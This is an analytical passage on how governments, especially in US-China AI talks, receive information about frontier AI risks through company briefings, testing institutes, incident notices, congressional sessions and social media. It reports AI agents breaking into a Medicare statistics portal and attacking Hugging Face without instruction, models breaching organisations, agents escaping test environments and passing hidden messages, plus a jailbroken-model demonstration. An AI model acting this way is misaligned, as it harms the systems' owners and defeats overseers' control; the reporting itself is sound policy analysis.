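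The American proposal was more specific than anything the two governments announced after Geneva. The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade* reports that Bessent wanted the two governments to have a shared view of goals and threats, and a way to notify each other of national-security incidents. Greer said export controls were not on the AI agenda. According to Singer, the Chinese had come to Geneva to discuss those controls.

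Export controls remain in place, and the same people negotiate over AI and trade. In Shenzhen, Trump sat with Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, whose departments had helped draft the latest chip restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Kimmel advises governments to leave export controls to the economic channels. But in 2026 the AI dialogue also runs through an economic channel, so keeping export controls out of it depends mostly on the self-restraint of Bessent and He.

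One advantage of this arrangement over Geneva is that Bessent is close to the president, so an agreement he supports is more likely to survive in Washington than one an acting envoy negotiates. But the Treasury has no tradition of AI work, and the Asia Society expects coordinating every other agency to stretch his small staff.

### Who can test and who can decide

The Asia Society calls the underlying problem the expertise-authority gap, because the people with the authority to make decisions do not understand AI systems and the people who understand them lack that authority. It analyzes both governments agency by agency.

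| Body | What it brings to talks | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Washington** | | |
| Treasury | The president's confidence, control of the trade channel | Staff, experience with AI |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department | The government's largest pool of model-testing expertise | Power to license a model or stop its release |
| National Security Agency | AI and cyber expertise, bureaucratic weight | A natural place in early talks with China, since it is an intelligence agency |
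| Office of the National Cyber Director | Cyber coordination, a large part in drafting the June executive order | A mandate beyond cybersecurity |
| Energy Department and its nuclear security agency | Classified tests of models for nuclear and radiological risk since April 2024 | A settled role in a framework built around cybersecurity |
| State Department's arms-control bureau | A remit for escalation and strategic stability | A method suited to commercial products |
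| White House science office | Kratsios's experience in promoting AI | Much past work on governing frontier models |
| **Beijing** | | |
| Foreign ministry | The right to speak for China in AI talks | Technical capacity, and the rank to direct other ministries |
| Commerce ministry | Export controls and trade tools | The last word in sensitive cases |
| Cyberspace Administration | Clearance of generative AI services | A remit for frontier risk as a whole |
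| Planning commission | Influence over investment and data centres | Technical specialism in model safety |
| Public-security and state-security ministries | Cyber enforcement and intelligence | Responsibility for testing frontier models |
| China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | Member institutes that test models | Negotiating authority, and any testing of its own |

Collin Burns, a former researcher at the AI company Anthropic, became head of CAISI in April 2026. The White House pushed him out four days later because he had worked at Anthropic. Much of the world's experience with frontier models is inside a handful of companies, so a government that rules out people who have worked at them will have few left who can both judge a model and speak for the state.

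The Asia Society reports that Commerce Department officials used export-control law to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model. This suggests that the government has more control over frontier models than the Asia Society concludes when it calls American powers to monitor, evaluate or hold them back "basically non-existent". The department holds a strong power over models, but in a different office from its testers. The United States still lacks a rule for which test results should lead to which decisions. The June order may supply part of one, since security agencies are to work with CAISI on a classified benchmark for deciding which models need review. Because the benchmark is classified, American negotiators may not be free to disclose their own threshold, which could make it hard to agree one with Beijing.

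In Beijing the difficulty has more to do with rank. The foreign ministry relies on outside experts such as Xue Lan, who founded Tsinghua University's institute for AI governance and chairs a national expert committee. Neither he nor the ministry can give orders to the security services or the army. The Asia Society thinks that Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, could matter more than any of the negotiators. He oversees the internet regulator, so its warnings about AI can reach the top leadership quickly, while the army has its own channel to them. An American who explains an incident clearly to He Lifeng cannot assume that the explanation will reach Xi through either channel.

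The two sides also lack matching institutions. CAISI is a US government agency, while CnAISDA is a Chinese network of universities, laboratories and think tanks, so American testers have no obvious counterpart to contact.

As a remedy, the Asia Society proposes several layers of contact over one to two years instead of a single treaty. Technical bodies would compare evaluation methods, and security and diplomatic officials would oversee them. The first joint measures would cover risks that both governments already recognise, especially misuse in cyberattacks and biology. CAISI would get more money, China would give real authority to a few of CnAISDA's members, and the White House would appoint someone who can deal with both industry and government. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, adds that for the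 incident channel, each country would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and would probably need to assign technical staff to the work.

These proposals are sensible, but the order of topics is open to question. The Asia Society leaves loss of control for "the most optimistic scenario", even though the incidents that alarmed governments in the summer involved agents acting outside their authorisation. Triolo himself names an agent's unauthorised access to websites as a likely trigger for a notification. The analysis also has less independent support than it appears to, because Triolo is an honorary fellow of the Asia Society's China centre, the analysis draws on his writing, and Reuters and VOA both asked him to comment on the talks.

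### What former negotiators expect from a first round

Before the September summit, Kimmel ran a survey for a piece in the newsletter ChinaTalk. He asked seven former US officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China, and six people active in unofficial talks on AI safety, to rate twelve possible topics for government talks. They scored each topic from 1 to 5 on feasibility, the chance that the talks would make real progress, and again on its value in reducing serious risks.

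Both groups thought cooperation was valuable. The former officials rated only two topics above 50% for feasibility: nuclear risk, and using new models to close security holes in open-source software. The AI safety group was more hopeful about almost every topic and thought the topics were more urgent. When Kimmel combined the two ratings, four topics ranked highest: AI's contribution to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats; biosecurity controls on models; non-state actors; and nuclear risk.

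In a group of seven, one person changing an answer by two points on the five-point scale moves the average by almost 0.3, so the exact ranking means little. Kimmel also found his respondents through his own contacts and their referrals. The difference in mood between the groups is more believable because it appeared on nearly every topic and has an obvious cause. The former officials had watched agreements fail. In 2023, during the dispute over a Chinese balloon in American airspace, the US defence secretary tried to call his Chinese counterpart on a crisis line, but the Chinese military did not connect him. In 2015 China and the United States promised not to hack and steal trade secrets with the intent of helping their own companies, but neither trusted the other to judge intent.

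Kimmel concludes that a first round should set up a working group on one or two subjects, begin with easy exchanges of information and leave treaties aside. He wants the two governments to tell each other about incidents they have seen and what they learned from them. He suggests that officials fill gaps in their own knowledge by publishing a call for comments, as Washington did when it set up its Board of Trade with China, and by asking laboratories and researchers which safety efforts would fail without the other government's cooperation.

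Some former officials also value the talks because they think the dialogue gives Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). If they are right, a delegation without specialists has two disadvantages, since it can neither explain the American evidence nor recognise a revealing answer from the Chinese side. Chris McGuire, formerly of the NSC, told a panel that September's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship allows. He still thought that talking could help both governments understand the risks.

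### Track II: what unofficial talks supply

Track I talks are official talks between governments. In Track II talks, experts and former officials meet without authority to commit anyone. Track 1.5 talks also include some serving officials. Kimmel cites a count of twelve such dialogues on AI between China and the West. R. David Edelman, a guest on Brookings' *From Geneva*, has had seven years in one to learn the other side's vocabulary, which is longer than the official dialogue has existed.

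One of these groups met in Thailand in the same week as the Geneva talks. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* describes an exercise from the group's earlier sessions, in which a weapon with a faulty algorithm hits a plane and kills the other country's pilot. The participants soon saw that nobody would believe it was an accident unless the country responsible had already done a great deal of work on safety standards and openness. They went on to draft guidelines for testing military AI, with rules for investigating accidents. The incident channel of 2026 has to solve a similar problem, which the group had worked on years earlier.

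The group also found that the two sides meant different things by "lethal autonomous weapon". Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre, said they talked past each other until both put their definitions on paper. The Chinese text used a word that translated as "platform" where the Americans had written "system".

Such findings reach officials mostly through personal contact. The American participants met staff from the Pentagon's policy and technology offices before the Thailand session and planned to meet them again afterward. One former official described debriefing old colleagues "over a beer". He credited Track II with getting AI onto the agenda of the 2023 Biden-Xi meeting, saying it had made officials comfortable enough to recommend the subject to their leaders. He was judging his own project, but his explanation is plausible.

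Much can get lost on this route. A conversation over a beer may leave no record, and the colleague who heard it may be gone after the next election. Participants also hold things back. In *Topics for track IIs*, Guest and Williams (2024) warn that a technical exchange could teach a rival how to build a stronger system or reveal how capable one's own systems are. They recommend safer subjects, such as lessons from outside audits or possible routes to an accident. That is prudent, but an official who relies on Track II will hear more about how to run a test than about the newest model's results. According to the Asia Society, US officials, including CAISI's, have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety researchers even when both attended the same international meetings.

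### One phrase with two meanings

After the New York talks, Bessent said the new channel would be called the "US-China AI dialogue". Five days later it had been renamed the Super Intelligence Dialogue. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House said both leaders had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Trump objects that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, as *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi* explains. China's foreign ministry had announced the same project in May as a "government-to-government dialogue on AI".

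Researchers have long used "superintelligence" to mean AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks, and the industry's usual assessment is that no existing system comes close. In Bessent's version of the understanding reached in Shenzhen, which Rediff quotes, humans must take part in any military decision that "SI" makes. This promise covers the targeting software that armies use now if SI means AI in general, but nothing that exists yet if it has the researchers' meaning. In Xinhua's account, Xi spoke of AI, so both leaders probably intended the broad reading. But the understanding is oral, and a general who wanted to keep an automated system could rely on the narrow reading.

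The confusion can also affect briefings at home. An official who has adopted the administration's vocabulary could mistake the Future of Life Institute's call for a ban on developing superintelligence for a demand to ban all AI, and reject it for that reason.

Negotiators sometimes leave a term vague on purpose so that both sides can sign, and the officials who met in New York surely know what Trump means by SI. The vagueness is riskier for people who must apply the text later, such as a duty officer deciding whether an event is a serious "SI incident". Other shared terms are also vague. In July Xi called for AI that is "secure and controllable", which Kimmel notes can mean protecting users or protecting a country's own technology from foreigners. When a reporter asked Trump after Shenzhen what the minimal safeguards he and Xi both favoured would involve, Trump replied that they had not gone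 into definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

### Whether good staff are enough

The split between expertise and authority has a reasonable defence. Ministers negotiate over nuclear weapons without being physicists and over fisheries without being biologists. Their staff supply the technical knowledge, and their own skill lies in judging what the other side wants and what their own government will accept. On this view, a Treasury secretary needs to understand neural networks about as well as he understands the chemistry of a product on the tariff list.

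Bessent's record gives the argument some support. In May he named Anthropic's Mythos as the model behind the latest jump in capability and said which companies he expected to follow. His stated worry then was misuse by non-state actors. By 10 November his prepared remarks, as The Straits Times reported them, included alerts about serious incidents and keeping human judgment in command of the technology. Either he or his speechwriters had learned from the events of the summer, and it matters little for a division of labour which of them it was.

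The argument assumes that the staff exist, but small foreign ministries often lack them. A ministry with a few dozen diplomats might give AI to someone who already covers telecommunications and cybersecurity, and who moves to another post in two or three years. China's foreign ministry can consult Tsinghua, while a small state may have no such institute and will depend on the UN panel, a larger ally or a company. Since the panel makes no recommendations, the diplomat must work out alone what the evidence implies for the country's position. The easiest course is to adopt a regional group's text or to say nothing, and other delegations may mistake silence for indifference.

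Even a principal with excellent staff will sometimes be without them, as Bessent was when he spoke alone with He. Suppose He had asked whether an agent that leaves its test environment but does no damage should count as an incident. Bessent could answer without knowing how agents get out, but he would need to know that they have, and that a harmless escape can be the only warning before a harmful one. Otherwise, he might quickly concede the point and never mention it to the people who could have told him how much it mattered.

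A principal also has to choose between advisers. The Office of the National Cyber Director has reason to present AI as a matter of network defence, and a company has reason to call its own model safe. Kimmel's two panels were both well informed but disagreed about what talks could achieve. A minister without technical training can compare their advice by asking who ran the test, on which version of the model, how long ago, and what the adviser's organisation stands to gain. These questions take little time to learn, but an official who does not know how quickly test results go out of date will not think to ask them.

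## How official channels inform governments, and where they fail

Officials rarely test AI models themselves. They hear about a new model from the company that built it, a government institute that examined it before release, a notice that something has gone wrong, or a briefing on other people's findings. At each step somebody decides what to leave out, and information can be months old by the time it reaches a negotiator.

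### What companies tell officials

In 2024, before OpenAI released its first reasoning model (one that works through a problem in steps before it answers), its staff briefed senior US officials, including some from the National Security Council and the Energy Department. The staff said they believed OpenAI was four to six months ahead of its competitors. Katrina Mulligan, who works on OpenAI's ties with the military and intelligence agencies, described the briefing at a conference in June 2025 (The Washington Times, 2025). The Chinese company DeepSeek matched the advance five months after the briefing.

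The estimate of the timing was therefore about right. Mulligan said the surprise was that the first laboratory to catch up was Chinese, which she called a jarring moment for both the US government and her company. It is unclear from her reported remarks whether OpenAI had told the officials to expect an American rival or everyone had assumed one. OpenAI could measure its own model but had to guess at what other laboratories had not yet released. The officials heard a single number that combined the two, so they had little reason to trust the guess less than the measurement.

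Company briefings are at least quick. On 23 April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee, in separate classified sessions, on what their new models meant for cybersecurity. The staff heard about Anthropic's Mythos Preview while the company was still withholding it from the public for fear of the damage it could do by exploiting security flaws. News' *OpenAI, Anthropic brief US House Committee over new AI models* (2026), which relays a report by Axios, adds that committee members also watched a demonstration of jailbroken models (models whose safeguards someone has bypassed). The demonstration covered school shootings and bombings, and Representative August Pfluger afterwards called what he had seen "very scary".

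A politician will probably remember such a demonstration longer than a chart. But it was about what people might do with AI, and someone who relied on it alone to understand the risk would have been unprepared for the Hugging Face attack less than three months later.

Contacts at higher levels are less formal, and outsiders learn little about them. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat* that OpenAI's chief executive and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia were due to meet Senator Mark Warner in the last week of July, days after the breakout became public. On 15 September, Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, discussed safety risks remotely with the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

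The second conversation had no visible effect. According to The Straits Times' *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety*, a defence official said afterwards that the department's stance on Anthropic had not changed. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company in a dispute over military use of its models, and Anthropic was suing. Michael had also publicly rejected a departing Anthropic researcher's warning that AI could kill everyone. He may have heard good evidence on 15 September and discounted it because of who presented it.

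Executives can also use their access to stop a policy. Michael Garcia, who left a senior policy post at the US cybersecurity agency in June, told Sanger and Volz that technology executives had phoned the president about proposals they disliked, and that these calls had changed or stopped policies. Such a call bypasses everyone in government whose job is to check technical claims. Garcia also said that officials were afraid of getting ahead of the president, which gives staff a reason not to send up a warning he has already dismissed.

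### The testing institutes

Government testing is the main alternative to relying on what companies say about their own models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart examine frontier models before release, under voluntary agreements with the laboratories. In principle, they can learn what a model does weeks before anyone else outside the company. But they can test only the models that laboratories submit, and the government decides who sees the findings.

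The US Commerce Department's AI testing centre published fewer findings as 2026 went on. The centre, previously called CAISI, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In August, Congress began asking why its reports on the safety of AI systems had stopped. In November, the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

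Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported on 12 October that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the centre's staff had been instructed to report informally to a White House office. Supporters of the change think it could bring the centre more prominence and money. It could also help negotiators, because a tester who works near the president's advisers can answer a question the same day. Critics fear the White House will soften or withhold findings to suit the industry. If the centre published its results, outsiders could at least notice when that happened.

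Legislators have had trouble learning even the rules for testing. The executive order of 2 June required the administration to write a framework for evaluating advanced models. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that the White House met its deadline around the start of August but did not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. Even Warner, the most senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, had to ask by letter. He and four other Democratic senators wrote on 3 August to request an unclassified account of how the administration limits access to advanced models.

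*As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) described the White House and the companies working on safety measures in secret that same week. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 6 October, when two more Democratic senators asked how much the industry had influenced it. The review also leaves out open-source models, which many Chinese firms release, so American testers will learn little about Chinese capabilities from it.

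Other governments have less direct access to this information. PassBlue's *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side*, an opinion essay by a former UN official, asks why two countries are assured of testing before release and the other 191 UN members are not. The complaint is valid for access to unreleased American systems, though the count is unfair to China, where several institutes test models. In the summer, the US government cut off access to Anthropic's newest models, then allowed about a hundred American institutions to use one of them again. European officials could see that Washington had made a decision about a powerful model, but they had no right to see the evidence behind it.

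AISI publishes some of its research, including a May 2026 study of how fast AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks is growing, and diplomats from any country can read it. But a published trend is a poor substitute for test results on the model that a company will release next month. Test results can also leave out a great deal. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely agents act in the real world. If a tester checks only whether an agent booked the right flight, they will miss any serious mistake it made along the way, and a minister who reads that the agent passed will not know that such a mistake was possible.

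### Ninety-two days from Medicare to the prime minister's office

The best-documented incident notice of 2026 is the one OpenAI sent to Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened to the notice from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in parliament on 23 November.

An internal OpenAI agent, without the safeguards that public models have, was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. On 18 June in California (19 June in Australia), it then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. It discovered the break-in only when the Hugging Face attack prompted it to review billions of old test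 and training runs. Its security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August.

At 2.42 am Australian time on 10 September, OpenAI emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese counted 84 days from 18 June, and Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* repeats his figure. The gap was 83 days by either country's calendar, because the count of 84 starts on an American date and ends on an Australian one.

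The agency checked the inbox once a day and found the email on the afternoon of 11 September. Its staff began checking the report after the weekend. They confirmed the security hole on 15 September, rated the impact "low" and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber-intelligence agency. The responsible minister's advisers heard about it on 17 September and the prime minister's office on 19 September.

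The message reached the prime minister's office 92 days after the break-in. OpenAI took up to 54 days to record the incident and at least 29 more to send the email, and the last nine days passed inside the Australian government. OpenAI attributed the delay between recording the incident and sending the email to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It later conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

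Most of the delay was OpenAI's, but the nine days in Canberra matter more for the design of an incident channel between governments. The "low" rating was defensible for a leak of statistics and file names, but it did not reflect what a negotiator most needed to know, which was that an AI agent had broken in without anyone telling it to. Australia's AI Safety Institute could have explained this, but it did not hear of the incident until 19 September, after a ministerial aide asked whether anyone had told it. The agency's security chief replied that the initial effort had gone into handling it as a cyber incident.

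A meeting between leaders did not inform the government any sooner. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a second-hand account that relies on The Guardian, reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met Altman in September. Marles said Altman did not mention the breach. OpenAI's security team had recorded it weeks earlier, but it is unclear whether Altman knew by the time of the meeting.

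The Australian case did not qualify for the faster parts of OpenAI's procedure for publishing incidents. On 16 September the company published a reporting framework along with six other cases in which its models had misbehaved. Under the framework, incidents that affect a third party go on a "Slow Track". This caution is reasonable, because publicising a security hole before its owner has closed it invites others to use it, but it also means that the incidents governments care about most are published last. The Australian agency's security chief also planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement.

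Less is public about the other incidents. The main dates for the Hugging Face case come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and press coverage of it. Those for the Anthropic case come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | When the company knew | When a government learned | When the public learned |
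|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent enters Medicare portal | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | By 12 August | 10 September (email); 19 September (prime minister's office) | 23 September |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Not known | 16 July (the attack); late July (OpenAI's role) |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | April onwards, days not known | Not known | Not known | 30 July |
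| Google's test | May, day not known | Not known | Not known | Not known |

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself, so the public heard of the attack four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out. Services Australia noticed nothing until OpenAI wrote to it. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion, OpenAI might not have reviewed its old runs, and Australia might never have found out what had happened at Services Australia.

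Companies can notify an agency in private, so a government may have been told even when the date is missing. But negotiators who want to set a deadline for reporting incidents need to know how long companies now take to tell governments, and only the Australian case here includes that information.

### Closed briefings in Congress

On 14 September, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer asked for a classified briefing for all senators. He wanted senior administration officials to explain how they were testing powerful models, restricting technology transfers to China and preparing for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026). Because he asked about the government's actions, senators would have learned what the models could do only incidentally. The press does not appear to have reported that the briefing took place.

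A classified session can cover things a public hearing cannot, such as an unpatched security flaw. But the executive branch chooses which facts to present, and senators cannot check a doubtful claim with outside experts who lack clearance. Staff in another department who are preparing for talks with China may never learn what was said.

Schumer has held closed meetings on AI before. As majority leader in 2023, he organised nine "AI Insight Forums", at which technology executives spoke to senators. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, complain that neither the press nor the public could assess the executives' claims and that the Senate never released a full record. They objected in writing at the time. They also partly blame the secrecy for the failure of several AI bills, but this is harder to establish because Schumer blamed Republicans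 for leaving the negotiations. Either way, the missing record is a problem because a senator who joined in 2025 cannot look up what colleagues heard two years earlier or check which predictions came true.

Two days after Schumer's request, senators from both parties could attend a separate closed briefing arranged by Senator Bernie Sanders. The speakers were to be Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work that underlies modern AI; Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute; and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. Stan (2026) reported beforehand in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* that nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak. The session was to last an hour, which allowed about 20 minutes for each speaker, less any time for questions.

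Little is known about what they said. When someone asked Hinton how long lawmakers had to act, he answered, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year." NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026), which draws on NBC News, presents this as part of the briefing, while Fourlis (2026), in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, reports that he gave the warning as he left. He told reporters that AI was now designing better AI and would get out of control unless people slowed it down. He has also called the Hugging Face breach a "little Chernobyl". Cotra's remarks to the senators would be more useful to a negotiator, because she had studied how the agents behaved, but no account of them seems to exist.

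Fourlis, citing NBC, reports that only one Republican senator attended the briefing. Republicans controlled the Senate at the time, so the briefing mostly did not reach the people who could have scheduled a vote. It also produced no transcript or sworn testimony for absent senators to read or experts to correct.

No one has traced any legislation to the briefing. In the same week, a Republican senator tried to fast-track a bill that would let the government shut down dangerous AI systems, but a single objection from a fellow Republican stopped it (The News International, *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI*, 2026). This failure is weak evidence of how persuasive Hinton was. He told CNN that a kill switch would not work in the long run, so even a senator he had convinced might have had doubts about the bill.

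Congress was also short of time. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* reported that the House had four legislative days left before members went home to campaign. Josh Gottheimer, a House Democrat who sits on several subcommittees for AI and cybersecurity, told Sanger and Volz that AI was moving too fast for lawmakers to keep up and that someone should brief them regularly. Lawmakers and aides in both parties said that until that month, many members had noticed AI only because of public hostility to new data centres.

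### Open testimony at the Security Council

Unlike Hinton's briefing, the Security Council session that France convened on 23 September was public, and senior ministers from several governments attended. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Council that badly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole. Altman said, "We could lose control of the future to AI." Both asked governments to set safeguards and to keep the power of AI from ending up with one company or country.

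Amodei was the more specific of the two. Borenstein and Peltz report that he asked states to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing and for handling misuse and loss of control. If states could verify capabilities themselves, they would rely less on what people like Amodei tell them.

The executives delivered warnings and requests, but the press accounts quote no test results or incident details that a delegation could have used. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, could have described an attack from the victim's side, but he spoke over a faulty connection. Borenstein and Peltz mention no decision by the Council, where the United States has a veto and had just rejected new global structures. The American-Chinese incident channel that followed two days later did not result from the session,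 because Bessent had already discussed it with Chinese officials on 20 September.

### How quickly a briefing goes out of date

An accurate briefing on what AI can do becomes less accurate every month. Suppose that the length of task AI can complete doubles every *d* months. A briefing that is *t* months old then understates it by a factor of

2^(*t*/*d*).

With a doubling time of four months, the length of the tasks that AI agents can finish grows by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, in six months and 2^3, or 8, in twelve. If an official learned in January that agents could finish jobs that take a person an hour, then by the following January agents would be able to finish jobs that take a person a full working day. Nearly seven months passed between the briefing of House staff on 23 April and the Shenzhen summit, which gives a factor of 3.3.

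The most widely used figures for task length come from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on tasks, most of them in software, and then finds the task length at which a given model succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In May, AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months, using METR's figures for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. The UN panel gave a range of four to seven months.

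Four months is therefore a reasonable middle value for the doubling time, but the result depends heavily on it. A year-old briefing is wrong by a factor of 3.3 if the doubling time is seven months, and by a factor of about 17 if it is 89 days.

The measure has other limits. A model that can do tasks eight times as long is not eight times as dangerous, and a model that succeeds half the time is too unreliable for most real work. Progress in software is also weak evidence of how much a model would help someone make a pathogen. METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, and the strongest model it had tested had already reached that level. Nobody could therefore use METR's measurements to confirm that the trend continued while the United States and China were negotiating.

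Knowledge of past incidents stays current longer than capability figures do. It will still be true next year that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without instructions to do so. An official with little time for AI could reasonably learn the incidents well once and ask for new capability figures before each meeting.

### When the developer is the main source

AI companies can benefit from almost anything they tell a government. Reassuring officials may spare a company new rules. Alarming them can help too, because a warning that a model is dangerously good at hacking also advertises its ability, and strict rules may burden smaller rivals more. Tucker describes technology companies offering the administration ideas in August to keep receiving federal contracts. Security practitioners surveyed by IST complained that the government takes such claims "on faith rather than measurement", according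 to the report quoted by Cybersecurity Dive.

Altman's public statements in September would have given officials different ideas of what OpenAI wanted, depending on which speech they heard. On 15 September, at a business conference in San Francisco, he acknowledged concerns about AI but argued that companies would pace the technology safely without regulation. Eight days later he told the Security Council that governments had to set safeguards. Both accounts are reporters' paraphrases, and he may have been referring to different rules.

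Some company statements deserve more trust, especially admissions that hurt the company. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in in its own records and reported it, though late, and Anthropic disclosed breaches by its own models. These admissions can still be incomplete. According to Stan, six research groups said in September that OpenAI's agents had passed messages through at least ten more sites, which nobody had previously disclosed. Altman and Amodei have both promoted outside evaluators as a check on their companies, but a company can limit what evaluators see or stop using them.

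Leaving the companies out, as Sanders did, also excludes the only people who know the unreleased models well. The people who replace them have commitments of their own, such as the ban on superintelligence that Tegmark's institute seeks. House Speaker Mike Johnson instead wanted Congress to sit down with the leading AI executives. Either audience would hear claims it could not check on the spot.

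Records from a third party help with that, but they tend to arrive late. The Australian emails, which let outsiders compare OpenAI's timetable with the government's, came out on 23 November, four days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

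## How social media and specialist commentary inform officials

In September 2026, a warning about AI posted on social media reached officials much faster than one sent by email. A researcher resigned from Anthropic in a thread on the social network X on 8 September, and members of Congress were responding to it the next day. OpenAI's email about the Medicare break-in arrived in an Australian inbox on 10 September and took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Many more officials heard of the thread than of the email, even though the email described an incident and the thread contained few facts that a negotiator could use.

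### The two-step flow

*Personal Influence* (1955), by the sociologists Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld, is the classic account of how people hear about subjects they do not follow. Lazarsfeld's team had earlier interviewed voters in an Ohio county repeatedly during the 1940 presidential election, and many said that conversations had shaped their choice more than newspapers or radio. The book draws on interviews with about 800 women in Decatur, Illinois, about who had influenced them on shopping, fashion, films and public affairs. In the theory that came out of this work, the two-step flow of communication, the media reach opinion leaders, who follow a subject closely, and most other people learn about it from them. These leaders tended to be specialists, so a woman whose friends asked her about clothes was usually not the one they asked about politics.

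Later research limited the theory. Paul Deutschmann and Wayne Danielson found in 1960 that most people heard big news stories directly from the media and discussed them afterwards. For such stories, opinion leaders mainly help people interpret news they have already heard.

Ministers often learn about AI secondhand, as voters who do not follow politics learn about politics. Researchers publish results or post about them on X, and newsletter writers and podcasters explain them. Congressional aides, ministry staff and journalists follow these explanations and pass a sentence or two on to officials. For example, the newsletter ChinaTalk carried Kimmel's survey of former negotiators before the September summit. A finding can easily go through three or four steps before it reaches an official, and someone shortens it at each one.

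### From Coxon's thread to Trump's reply

Jacob Coxon, 27, had worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. On 8 September he wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure on it but did not call it fake. He said that researchers who could see the danger carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

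Anthropic staff backed Coxon the same evening. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend), put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade" and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Samuel Marks, also a researcher there, wrote that senior employees were generally more worried than junior ones. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) reproduces much of what the three wrote. Coxon was fairly junior, and Scripps News' *'Gambling with our lives'*, a story from CNN's wire service, attributes part of the attention his warning received to Hubinger's reply.

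Commentators and journalists then relayed the message. At 12.24 am Washington time on 9 September, the commentator Yashar Ali (2026) summarised Coxon's and Hubinger's posts on the newsletter platform Substack. Shortly after six that morning, the news company Axios published VandeHei and Allen's *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). They addressed part of it to "members of Congress and those in relevant federal agencies", who they thought needed to know what AI's creators feared, but conceded that the warnings were vague and impossible to validate. Their article also includes a passage on how to think about the news, as Katz and Lazarsfeld would have expected of an opinion leader.

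Lawmakers responded during the day. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wrote on X that Congress should convene a special session on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce legislation to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, called the thread "exhibit number 739" for his bill to require a kill switch in AI systems, according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* (2026). Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was more cautious and wrote that "we need AI to flourish".

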